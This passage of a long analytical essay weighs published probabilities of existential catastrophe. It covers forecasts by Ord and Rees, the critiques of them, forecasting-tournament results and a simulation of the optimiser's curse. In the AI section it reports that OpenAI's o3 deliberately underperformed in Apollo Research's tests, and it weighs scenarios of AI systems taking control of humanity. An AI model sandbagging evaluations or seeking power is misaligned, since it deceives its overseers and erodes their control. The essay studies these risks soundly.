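Stern accepts that Ord probably wasn't aiming for calibration, since he offered his figures as a guide to the order of magnitude. Stern suggests reading the table as a ranking instead, in which an asteroid is much less likely to ruin our future than climate change, and climate change much less likely than AI. (He would put AI a good deal lower himself.)

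On this reading, only the order of the risks counts as evidence. Ranks can't be added to produce a total probability, so someone who accepts only the ranking has no reason to believe Ord's figure of one in six. A ranking also doesn't show whether AI deserves twice as much money as pandemics or a hundred times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader argument about AI. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) starts from the ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

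One way to support a probability estimate is to point to similar cases in the past. Insurers do this with car accidents, and they get fairly similar answers from any of several reasonable groups of drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

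Theory can also support an estimate. Astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates don't address whether people would stay in control.

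Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't make a forecaster credible about AI catastrophe when the forecaster has neither past cases nor a theory to work from. They point out that success at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible about an alien landing, and they think AI catastrophe is just as remote from anything forecasters have practised on.

In a thought experiment about rare events, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent record.

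This is less damaging than it sounds. The numbers are so large mainly because only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. We could instead test them only on events that have almost no chance of happening. If each event had a 1% chance, at least one of 300 would happen 95% of the time, so if none happened, that would be strong evidence against the second forecaster. Ord's 10% for AI would be easier to test than a 1% estimate if there were other events like it. The main obstacle is the lack of similar events, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about that.

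Their argument applies to the largest estimate in Ord's table and, with small changes, to his estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, but not to his asteroid estimate. They also limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so to them, and can't do that with a number nobody can explain.

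### The case for stating a number

People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it, and the decision implies a probability. Suppose a country of 70 million people rejects a £1 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction this century. Its government normally pays up to £2 million to save a life, so the programme would be worth its cost if it saved 500 lives on average, which it would do at a risk of about 1 in 14,000. By rejecting the programme, the government acts as if the risk is lower than that, even if it counts only its own living citizens and no official has ever written down a probability.

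Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute. He said that people in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates let them say whether they are more or less worried than the people who made them, and why. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s for similar reasons.

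Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a judgment about the probability of unprecedented events, though they don't give a number. They advise governments not to restrict the development of AI because they think restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They partly avoid the problem by favoring policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. This works well for measures that have other benefits and few drawbacks. But some measures are justified only if the risk is high, and a government that rejects them has taken a position on how high it is. The remaining disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor place on those who want restrictions.

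Words can also hide disagreements that numbers would reveal, which was Ord's main reason for giving figures. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views on AI as optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. The story is at least as good an argument for stating numbers, because without the 15%, her listeners would not have known that her optimism included a risk close to Ord's total.

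Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective, but he made them easier to criticise by publishing a separate one for each danger. Aird, for example, could object that the estimate for environmental damage looks too high next to the one for nuclear war. Rees's 50% isn't open to that kind of objection because it is a single overall figure.

Making assumptions explicit has sometimes helped people agree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long deadlock in California between oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies over what to do with old offshore oil platforms. A model helped them discuss particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on a plan, which became law. This example supports writing out the steps of an estimate more than giving only a total. However, the effects on fish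 around an oil platform are easier to settle than what a superintelligence would do.

Even a rough number contains some information. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of Tanzania's population. Most people don't know it, but they know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so their guesses aren't worthless. But guesses about small probabilities have no such limits. In another of titotal's examples, someone who knows little about volcanoes tries to be humble by giving a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The best scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is roughly 700 times too high.

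How much such errors matter depends on what people use the number for. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) distinguishes three purposes. To compare the costs and benefits of a programme, you need a fairly accurate probability. To decide which danger to tackle first, you may only need to know which is more likely. To get different groups to cooperate, you may only need a minimum that they all accept. Bostrom used 1% in this last way, as a risk high enough to justify serious attention. People who accept that minimum can work together without settling whether the true figure is 5% or 25%.

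Rowe and Beard warn that an overconfident number can be worse than none. They often prefer a range, such as one published estimate of 0.001% to 7% a year for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The 7% at the top is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but officials may ignore it if they conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows anything.

Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to Beard, Rowe and Fox in a paper that he introduced in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He proposed splitting the probability into the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, and the chance that it would be severe enough to count. Ord did this when he multiplied 5% by 2%. Baum also observed that the easiest methods to use give the worst results, and that people often don't need a probability to make a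 decision. If a safety measure costs almost nothing, for example, there is little point in taking a year to find out whether the risk is 1% or 3%.

Beard, Rowe and Fox replied in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) that they agreed with most of this, including the trade-off between ease and quality, but thought researchers in the field could easily improve both at once. That seems right for personal estimates, since Rees could have added a range and a page of reasoning to his 50% without learning any new method.

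### The 2022 tournament

The nearest thing to a test of such judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on existential risk or on a particular danger, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people who had predicted events up to two years ahead with unusual accuracy.

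An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk because feedback about accuracy comes so slowly. After an extinction, there would also be no one left to reward. The organisers therefore paid participants for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made and revised their forecasts in four stages, and the incentives favoured reasons that improved other people's accuracy.

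The median forecasts for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither the superforecasters' median nor the experts' contradicts Ord's one in six, because his figure also includes collapse and dystopia and covers twenty more years. But anyone who accepts both the superforecasters' 1% and Ord's figure must think that nearly all existential catastrophes leave survivors. Rees's even odds also look high. He compared the setback he feared to a catastrophic nuclear war, and even the experts gave only a 20% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

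The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently from Ord. They thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction, while Ord considers engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Some of the disagreement may arise because existential catastrophe is not the same as extinction. Still, it suggests that Ord's ranking is no more reliable than his percentages.

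Individual forecasts varied much more than the medians. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

The organisers had hoped that debate would bring people's views closer together, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Several of them later blamed the format. They had mostly exchanged written comments with a dozen or so near-strangers, and one said that replies often took more than a week.

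*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less flattering explanation, that participants may have looked for evidence that they were right all along, especially when no result could prove them wrong in their lifetimes. If they had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, they should have learned something from four months of argument. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about distant dates but not about near ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

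Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for diseases and nuclear war too. This may be reasonable, since badly governed countries would handle all three dangers badly. A person's general sense of how fragile the world is may also affect all their estimates. If that is true of Ord, his estimates are less independent than they look, and an error in one probably extends to the others.

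In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, this time with video calls as well as written discussions. It reports that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

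The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. So a large part of the dispute was about when things might go wrong, and an estimate for a single century makes the groups look further apart than they are.

The tournament has two other weaknesses as a check on Ord's estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, to which Ord belongs, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had probably seen his arguments or estimates before giving their own. About half of the experts also dropped out, so those who finished may not be typical.

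The institute also found that the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. As titotal recounts, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

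Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities and would probably be harder to sway. The percentage format alone can't explain Ord's figures, because he wrote them as "1 in X" in a table that includes a risk of one in a billion.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

The tournament also included questions about the near future, so that researchers could later compare each person's accuracy with their views on extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI and that the superforecasters did so by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had put the probability of this at 8.6%, and superforecasters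 at 2.3%.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the public, but the average individual didn't beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. Applied to extinction, that rule would be right every year until extinction happened. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the risks by 2100.

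A good short-term record is therefore no reason, so far, to prefer one participant's estimate of extinction to another's. A distinguished career in philosophy or astronomy seems no better a reason, since nobody has scored the person's forecasts. The results do give some reason to prefer a group's median to one person's number, because taking the median considerably improved accuracy on the short-term questions. Taking the median helps when people make different mistakes, but it would not remove a mistake about AI that they all shared.

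The surprises about AI do little to support the experts' higher estimates of extinction, or Ord's, because they mostly concern how soon AI becomes powerful. In the 2023 project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The Olympiad result is evidence that Ord's 50% chance of AI surpassing humans was too low, but it has little bearing on his 20% chance of catastrophe if it does.

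The next large set of questions closes in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

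## Whether the figures are too high

Critics can't use a forecaster's track record to judge whether one in six is too high, so they have looked for other evidence. James Fodor and David Thorstad examined particular dangers and found the case for high estimates weak. The blogger titotal argued that anyone who ranks many uncertain dangers will probably overestimate whichever one they rank highest. All three wrote mainly about Ord.

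### Engineered pandemics

Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, split the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic into five steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A germ that could kill everyone is biologically possible | 1% |
| People become able to make it within a century | 10% |
| Someone makes it and releases it | 20% |
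| Quarantine and other public measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |
| **All five** | **1 in 500,000** |

Ord's 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times as high.

Fodor was most doubtful about the first step. He took 7,000 people as the smallest population that could recover, so the germ would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity. The deadliest contagious disease he knew of, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of the people it infects. The germ would also have to spread in every climate and infect people long before they felt ill. These requirements may conflict, because a germ that kills nearly everyone probably makes them sick quickly, so they are easier to isolate. H5N1 influenza kills an estimated 60% of infected people, and Ord had described a Dutch experiment in which it became able to spread through the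 air between ferrets. Fodor pointed out that none of the six ferrets that caught it this way died.

He also thought hardly anyone would both want to release such a germ and be able to. Anyone who tried would have to test it on many people in different environments without the authorities noticing. A government couldn't easily use it as a deterrent, since proving that it had the germ would help other countries prepare a defence. And as biological techniques spread, most of the people who learn them want to prevent disease. Rees and Ord both worried about the few who don't, and Fodor was surprised that Ord never mentioned the many who do.

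One reader replied that natural germs are a poor guide to what is physically possible. That seems right, because natural selection doesn't favour killing every host, so Ebola's 90% fatality rate isn't an upper limit for a designed disease. Fodor's calculation also covers only extinction, while Ord's estimate includes a collapse that survivors never recover from.

Multiplying five guesses also multiplies their errors. If each of Fodor's probabilities is three times too low, the result is 243 times too low, and the true risk is about 1 in 2,000. That is still far below Ord's 1 in 30. A bigger problem is that an estimate of 1 in 500,000 requires near certainty that Ord's figure is wrong. If you think Fodor is probably right but give Ord's figure a 10% chance, your own estimate should be about 1 in 300, much closer to Ord's than to Fodor's. Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very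 seriously. His arguments are good reasons to go below 1 in 30, but they can't justify going as low as he did.

### Artificial intelligence

For AI, Fodor used four steps:

- AI outperforms people at essentially everything within a century: 50%
- It gains the power to dominate humanity: 10%
- It has a reason to do so: 10%
- It kills everyone or stays in control permanently: 10%

The product is 1 in 2,000, or one two-hundredth of Ord's estimate. Both men gave the first step a 50% chance, so they disagreed only about what would happen afterwards. Ord put the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists at 20%, while Fodor's estimates for the last three steps multiply to 0.1%.

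Several of Fodor's premises from 2020 are now out of date. He thought the AI methods of the time were deeply limited because each system learned a single task and had no human-like understanding of the world. He dismissed Ord's example of AI that learned to play Atari games because real tasks often have no clear score. An AI researcher who replied to the review bet that AI would work well in areas without a clear measure of success within five years. This happened in about two and a half years, with the release of ChatGPT. Fodor also thought scientists would probably simulate a whole human brain before anyone built general AI by other methods. Language models have since come much closer to general AI than brain simulation has.

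He also doubted that an AI without a body could win people's loyalty or control subordinates. The AI managers of a real café show that a body isn't necessary for managing people, though running a country is much harder than running a café.

These changes hardly affect Fodor's result. Raising the probability of the first step from 50% to 90% makes his estimate about 1 in 1,100. His low estimate comes from the other three steps, and events have provided much less evidence about those.

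Fodor objected that Ord had assumed an AI would try to maximise a reward, whereas people often settle for something good enough. Early language models supported this objection. But OpenAI's later model o3 sometimes did badly on purpose in Apollo Research's tests. This makes 10% look low for the chance that an AI has some reason to resist human control, although deceiving a tester is much less drastic than trying to rule the world.

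Fodor's doubt about permanence is less common in this debate. He argued that an AI's goals might change over the centuries, so humanity could eventually escape from a bad AI. The researcher who replied thought this very unlikely, and saw no reason to expect kinder goals later from an AI that cared so little about people that it subjugated them. This reply is stronger for an AI with fixed goals than for a society of many AIs whose goals keep changing.

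The same researcher offered two estimates using steps like Fodor's. The first was for a single AI that overpowers everyone:

80% × 5% × 30% × 99% ≈ 1.2%

The researcher thought it more realistic that many AI systems would take over together, and estimated that separately:

80% × 10% × 99% ≈ 8%

The 8% is close to Ord's 10%. Someone who splits a risk into steps usually imagines one route to disaster, and the product of the steps' probabilities leaves out all the others. This is a reason to expect Fodor's method to give answers that are too low, for pandemics as well as AI.

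### Thorstad's criticism of Ord

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023), a philosopher who shares many of the effective altruists' views, searched Ord's chapter for an argument that would support the estimate of 1 in 30 for pandemics. He found mostly familiar facts that sceptics also accept. He didn't offer a rival estimate.

Ord wrote that the Soviet biological weapons programme had 9,000 scientists and reportedly more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad quoted an expert who concluded that, as far as anyone knows, the programme produced nothing in twenty years that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also listed laboratory accidents, but a thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes viruses more dangerous modelled a worst case of 80 million deaths. Ord cited the Aum Shinrikyo cult as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad disputes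 that the cult had this aim, and adds that such a group would still need the means.

Thorstad thought Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics was unsupported too, since nobody believes that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the comparison should be with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than Covid. The same reader complained that Thorstad had used evidence about today's amateur biologists to judge a risk that extends over the whole century. Biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous, and there can't be direct evidence about it yet. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well.

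Thorstad also relied on what he called a sceptical consensus among experts, but a critic pointed out that his evidence for it came from only a few groups of researchers. Later interviews support part of his case. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, found that people with decades of laboratory experience consider biological weapons difficult to make, and that AI may not change this much in the near term. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that informed people still disagree, because no AI-assisted attack on that scale has happened.

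Thorstad is right that a reader can't reach 1 in 30 from Ord's published arguments, since Ord withheld some of his reasons. How low a reader's own estimate should be then depends on their starting assumptions. Thorstad thinks extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a burden of proof that Ord rejects. As a reviewer of a report on power-seeking AI, Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million.

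### Climate change

Thorstad began his series with climate change because there is more evidence about it than about AI or engineered diseases. He drew on a report by the researcher John Halstead. According to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, Halstead's best guess for the indirect existential risk is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. Ord's estimate for climate change is therefore at the top of the range Halstead found plausible.

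Part of the reason is that extreme warming has become less likely. In *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead puts the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C. The chance of 6°C once seemed higher than 10%, but he now puts it well below 1%.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is weakest on indirect risk. *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that economic models which leave out war and mass migration can't be used to estimate how likely climate change is to make civilisation collapse. It adds that this is no reason to think the risk is very high. But the omission makes 1 in 100,000 harder to defend, because so low a figure requires good evidence that nothing important is missing.

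Replacing Ord's figure with Halstead's would hardly change Ord's total, so Thorstad's criticism matters more for what it suggests about Ord's judgment. If Ord's figure is a hundred times too high where the evidence is good, his other figures may be too high as well. However, Ord gave 1 in 1,000 mainly because he couldn't rule out an unknown mechanism, and his reasons for worrying about AI are quite different.

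### The optimiser's curse

The *optimiser's curse* is the tendency of the top item in a ranking of uncertain estimates to be overestimated. Suppose threat A has a true risk of 0.25% and threat B has a true risk of 1%. A researcher estimates B almost correctly, at 1.1%, but puts A at 2%, eight times its true risk. This error puts A first. If the researcher had underestimated A by the same factor, it would have stayed near the bottom and nobody would have paid attention to it.

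The same problem arises in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize, so careful companies bid less than they think it is worth. The charity evaluator GiveWell similarly divides its estimate of the benefits of deworming by about eight, because the evidence depends heavily on one trial. In June 2026, titotal found no sign that anyone had made such a correction to an estimate of existential risk.

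To see how large the correction might be, titotal built a simulation, which *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* describes. It works as follows:

- Draw the true risks of 100 hazards from a power law with an exponent of 2. The lowest possible risk is 1 in 10 million, and only a tenth of hazards are more than ten times as dangerous as that.
- Multiply each true risk by a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
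- Find the hazard with the highest estimate and compare that estimate with its true risk.
- Repeat this several thousand times.

In the median run, the estimate for the top hazard was about 60,000 times too high. A hazard that seemed to have a 1% chance of killing everyone typically had a true risk of around one in a million. With only ten hazards, the estimate for the top hazard was about 1,000 times too high.

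We can approximate these results without a computer. The largest of 100 random errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which here is a factor of 100,000. The largest of ten is typically 1.5 standard deviations above it, which is a factor of 1,000. Since most of the true risks are within a factor of ten of one another, the hazard with the highest estimate is usually one with a very large error.

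Ord published about ten estimates, but titotal thinks it is fairer to count 100, because researchers also rejected many other dangers after a quick look. If a rough calculation had made one of those dangers look serious, it might have appeared in Ord's table.

### The size of the errors

The result depends mostly on how wrong the estimates typically are. In the next table, the figures 1,000 and 60,000 come from titotal, and the others are approximate calculations from the same model. An exponent of 1.5 means the true risks are much more spread out.

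| Typical error | 10 hazards, exponent 2 | 100 hazards, exponent 2 | 100 hazards, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Factor of 10 | 30 | 120 | 14 |
| Factor of 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |

Ord wrote that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. If that is his typical error, the curse makes his estimate for AI about three times too high, and the corrected figure is around 3%. If his typical error is a factor of 100, the corrected figure is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 600,000.

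titotal based the factor of 100 on how widely forecasters disagree. The spread of the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament suggests a smaller number, a standard deviation of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. With errors of that size, the top hazard would be about 80 times too high with ten hazards and several hundred times too high with a hundred. The real errors could be larger, since people who agree with one another can all be wrong.

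A reader called dan.pandori objected that titotal had made the errors too large and the differences between true risks too small. In response, titotal reran the model with an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The most dangerous hazard in one run was ten million times as dangerous as the least dangerous, but the median overestimate of the top hazard was still more than a factor of 100.

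The curse also inflates estimates most for the dangers we know least about. In another version, titotal mixed 50 well-understood hazards, whose estimates had errors of one order of magnitude, with 50 speculative ones, whose estimates had errors of two. The true risks in both groups came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative hazard looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If he also thinks his estimate for AI is much less certain than his estimate for nuclear war, he could correct for the curse and reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger.

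### The assumed true risks

Nobody knows how the true risks of human extinction are distributed. titotal chose a power law because many measures of danger roughly follow one, including the sizes of earthquakes and the death tolls of wars. But each of those measures covers events of a single type, while AI and asteroids are different types of risk. titotal considers the assumption that a power law also holds across types the one most likely to be wrong.

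With this power law, the chance that any of the 100 hazards has a true risk of 10% or more is only about 1 in 10,000. So the model almost rules out the possibility that Ord is right about AI before anyone makes an estimate. As titotal says, raising the minimum risk would not change the factor of 60,000 at first, but the factor would eventually have to fall. An estimate can't exceed 100%, so nobody can overestimate a risk by a factor of 60,000 unless the true risk is below 1 in 60,000.

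Another reader, Jack_S, objected that hazards are not random draws. People worry about AI because companies are trying to build machines that outperform humans, and they can update their estimates as those machines appear. This evidence should count for more than AI's position in a ranking. But it doesn't remove the curse, because the arguments used to get from evidence about AI to a probability of catastrophe can also contain large errors.

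Jim Buhler, also a reader, asked what average an estimate should move towards. An evaluator of health charities can look at hundreds of earlier programmes and see that very few were spectacularly effective, but we have no such list of extinction hazards with known probabilities. Someone who has already combined a sensible prior with the evidence has no reason to lower the result again because it ranked first. The difficulty is agreeing on the prior, which Ord and Thorstad also disagree about.

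Even someone who accepts the whole model shouldn't divide Ord's estimate by the median overestimate. A credence should reflect the average true risk, which is higher than the median because a few of the hazards that seem very dangerous really are. For a hazard estimated at 10%, the model implies a median true risk of about 1 in 2 million and an average of about 1 in 30,000. The average is about seventy times the median, though still far below 10%.

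### Shared errors and totals

The simulation gives each hazard an independent error, but real errors are probably related, as the tournament forecasts suggest. An error that affects all the estimates equally doesn't change which hazard ranks first. If half the variance of the errors is shared, the median overestimate caused by ranking ten hazards falls from about 1,000 to about 100. The shared error then makes the whole list too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the curse alone.

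Different groups also tend to put AI, disease and nuclear war near the top, whereas independent errors should put a different risk first each time. titotal attributes this to the groups influencing one another. In 1999 Yudkowsky considered a war with nanotechnology the greatest threat, but he later decided it was AI. His arguments and Bostrom's were well known among effective altruists before Ord published his table. Jack_S replied that AI researchers from other backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reached similar conclusions because the arguments were good.

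A selection effect may also influence which arguments people hear before anyone estimates a probability. If people who fear AI spend more time looking for arguments than people who don't, the public will hear more arguments for danger, even if there are equally good ones on the other side that nobody has found. In a post on the discussion site The Motte, Nuño Sempere gave this as one reason for his unease about very high estimates of AI risk, such as 80% by 2070.

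Ord's one in six, however, is a total, and adding estimates doesn't involve selecting the highest one. If each estimate is correct on average, the overestimates and underestimates cancel in the sum, even though the highest estimate is probably too high. In titotal's model they don't cancel, because each error multiplies the true risk. Suppose two hazards each have a true risk of 0.1%, and a researcher makes one estimate 100 times too high and the other 100 times too low. The estimates are 10% and 0.001%, so the total is about 10% instead of 0.2%. Whether one in six is too high therefore depends on whether Ord's errors are also multiplicative. If his estimate for AI is a good average over what better-informed people might say, as he intended, his total needn't be too high.

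The curse also isn't necessarily a reason to work on something else. Another reader, MaxReith, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the hazard with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the most dangerous one. The correction can change the order only when some estimates are much less certain than others.

### Whether the figures are too low

Our survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, even if we ignore the observation selection effects that Bostrom discussed. Surviving from 1945 to 2026 is only 1.75 times as likely under a negligible risk as under a risk of one in two per century.

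Critics who examine dangers one at a time can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. Fodor's review, for example, doesn't cover Ord's estimates for unforeseen and other human-made risks. Those estimates may also be too high, but a better argument about a known danger such as Ebola won't show that.

Mirror bacteria are one example. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and scientists have only recently begun to discuss them widely as a danger. *The Four Pillars* (ASB, 2025) describes an extreme case in which one such organism infects and kills people, animals and plants, persists in soil or dust, and perhaps spreads worldwide within several months. Fodor based his 1% for a germ that could kill everyone mostly on comparisons with ordinary human diseases. A germ that also destroyed crops and livestock would be much harder to survive, so his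 figure may be too low. In Ord's estimates, mirror bacteria may only move some risk from "unforeseen" to "engineered pandemics", leaving the total about the same.

The errors behind the optimiser's curse can also make risks look too small. If large errors push some hazards to the top of the list, others push dangerous hazards to the bottom, where nobody studies them. titotal agrees that people are probably underestimating some threats enormously, but thinks those threats are still unlikely. That conclusion follows from the assumption that nearly all true risks are tiny. Someone who thinks a few could be large has more reason to worry about overlooked hazards.

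### What would change each side's mind

For engineered pandemics, the main obstacle is secrecy. A panel of biologists that included sceptics could examine the reasons Ord withheld and publish only its probabilities. If the sceptics gave estimates near 3%, Thorstad would have the evidence he asked for. If the members who had been worried gave estimates near 1 in 10,000, Ord should lower his own a great deal. Research on whether mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory would also help, since it bears directly on Fodor's first step.

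Fodor's estimate for AI would rise most if AI systems repeatedly tried to gain power when they didn't know anyone was testing them, and managed to work together to do it. Raising his probability of such AI to 90%, and the probabilities of power and motive to 50% each, would give 2.3% even with his 10% for permanence unchanged. Ord should lower his estimate if people kept control of increasingly capable agents for years and researchers could show from the systems' inner workings that they weren't hiding other goals.

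For climate change, the missing evidence concerns war, famine and migration. In *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks*, Stott, Lo and colleagues ask for a full analysis of what is at stake, including a global food crisis and the collapse of ecosystems. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be hard to defend if such an assessment found that 3°C of warming could plausibly cause harvests to fail on several continents at once and lead to war between great powers.

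The optimiser's curse is the easiest to test. titotal suggested giving researchers a similar problem with known probabilities. They could, for example, estimate the share of deaths from each of a hundred causes in a country they know little about, without looking anything up. If their top estimates were only two or three times too high, there would be little reason to divide Ord's figures by thousands. Overestimates by a factor of 1,000 would be a strong reason to doubt his 10% for AI, since extinction is surely harder to estimate than causes of death.

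## How the figures spread through press, advocacy and policy

People could easily have seen Rees's 50% or Ord's one in six in a headline, a speech or a policy briefing without having read *Our Final Century* or *The Precipice*. The wording often changed as the figures spread. Rees's publishers were the first to conflate his odds for civilisation with odds for the human species. Ord and his co-authors dropped most of the caveats to his figure themselves, and other people then presented it as a probability of extinction.

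### Rees: from civilisation to the species

Rees wanted to call his book *Our Final Century?*, with a question mark. In his 2014 lecture, *The world in 2050 and beyond*, he recalled that his British publisher deleted the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. (His explanation was that Americans seek instant gratification.)

The subtitles also changed the subject. The British hardback, which Grayling reviewed in *Apocalypse Now*, was subtitled "Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?" According to WordDisk's article on the book, the American edition's subtitle was about how terror, error and environmental disaster threaten "Humankind's Future". Neither subtitle gave odds, but Penguin lists a later British paperback as "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", which applies the number in Rees's prologue to an event the prologue doesn't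 describe.

The publisher's description went further. The bookseller QBD's page, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, still describes Rees as suggesting that "our species has only a 50/50 chance" of surviving the century. Journalists who later made the same mistake may have relied on the book's cover.

Some press reports turned Martin Rees's estimate about civilisation into one about humanity. In 2018 Vox wrote that Rees had given civilisation a 50-50 chance, in a passage that his Cambridge centre reposted as *Vox interviews Martin Rees*. Salon then covered the Vox interview and put "humanity" in the headline. In January 2019 the Economist introduced an interview with Rees by saying that he had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50%. The centre reposted that too, as *Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019), so within a few months its website carried both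 the correct figure for civilisation and the incorrect one for extinction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, The National's *Coronavirus recipe for instability says futurist who predicted extinction event* described the figure as a 50 per cent chance of "humanity's demise".

Rees had already contradicted this reading. "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out," he said in the 2014 lecture, and he told Undark much the same in 2018. The reading persisted in Yetman's headline of November 2026, which again had him predicting humanity's odds of surviving. If Ord was right that Rees would put the chance of extinction below one in six, the Economist's figure is at least three times too high.

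### Ord: how the caveats disappeared

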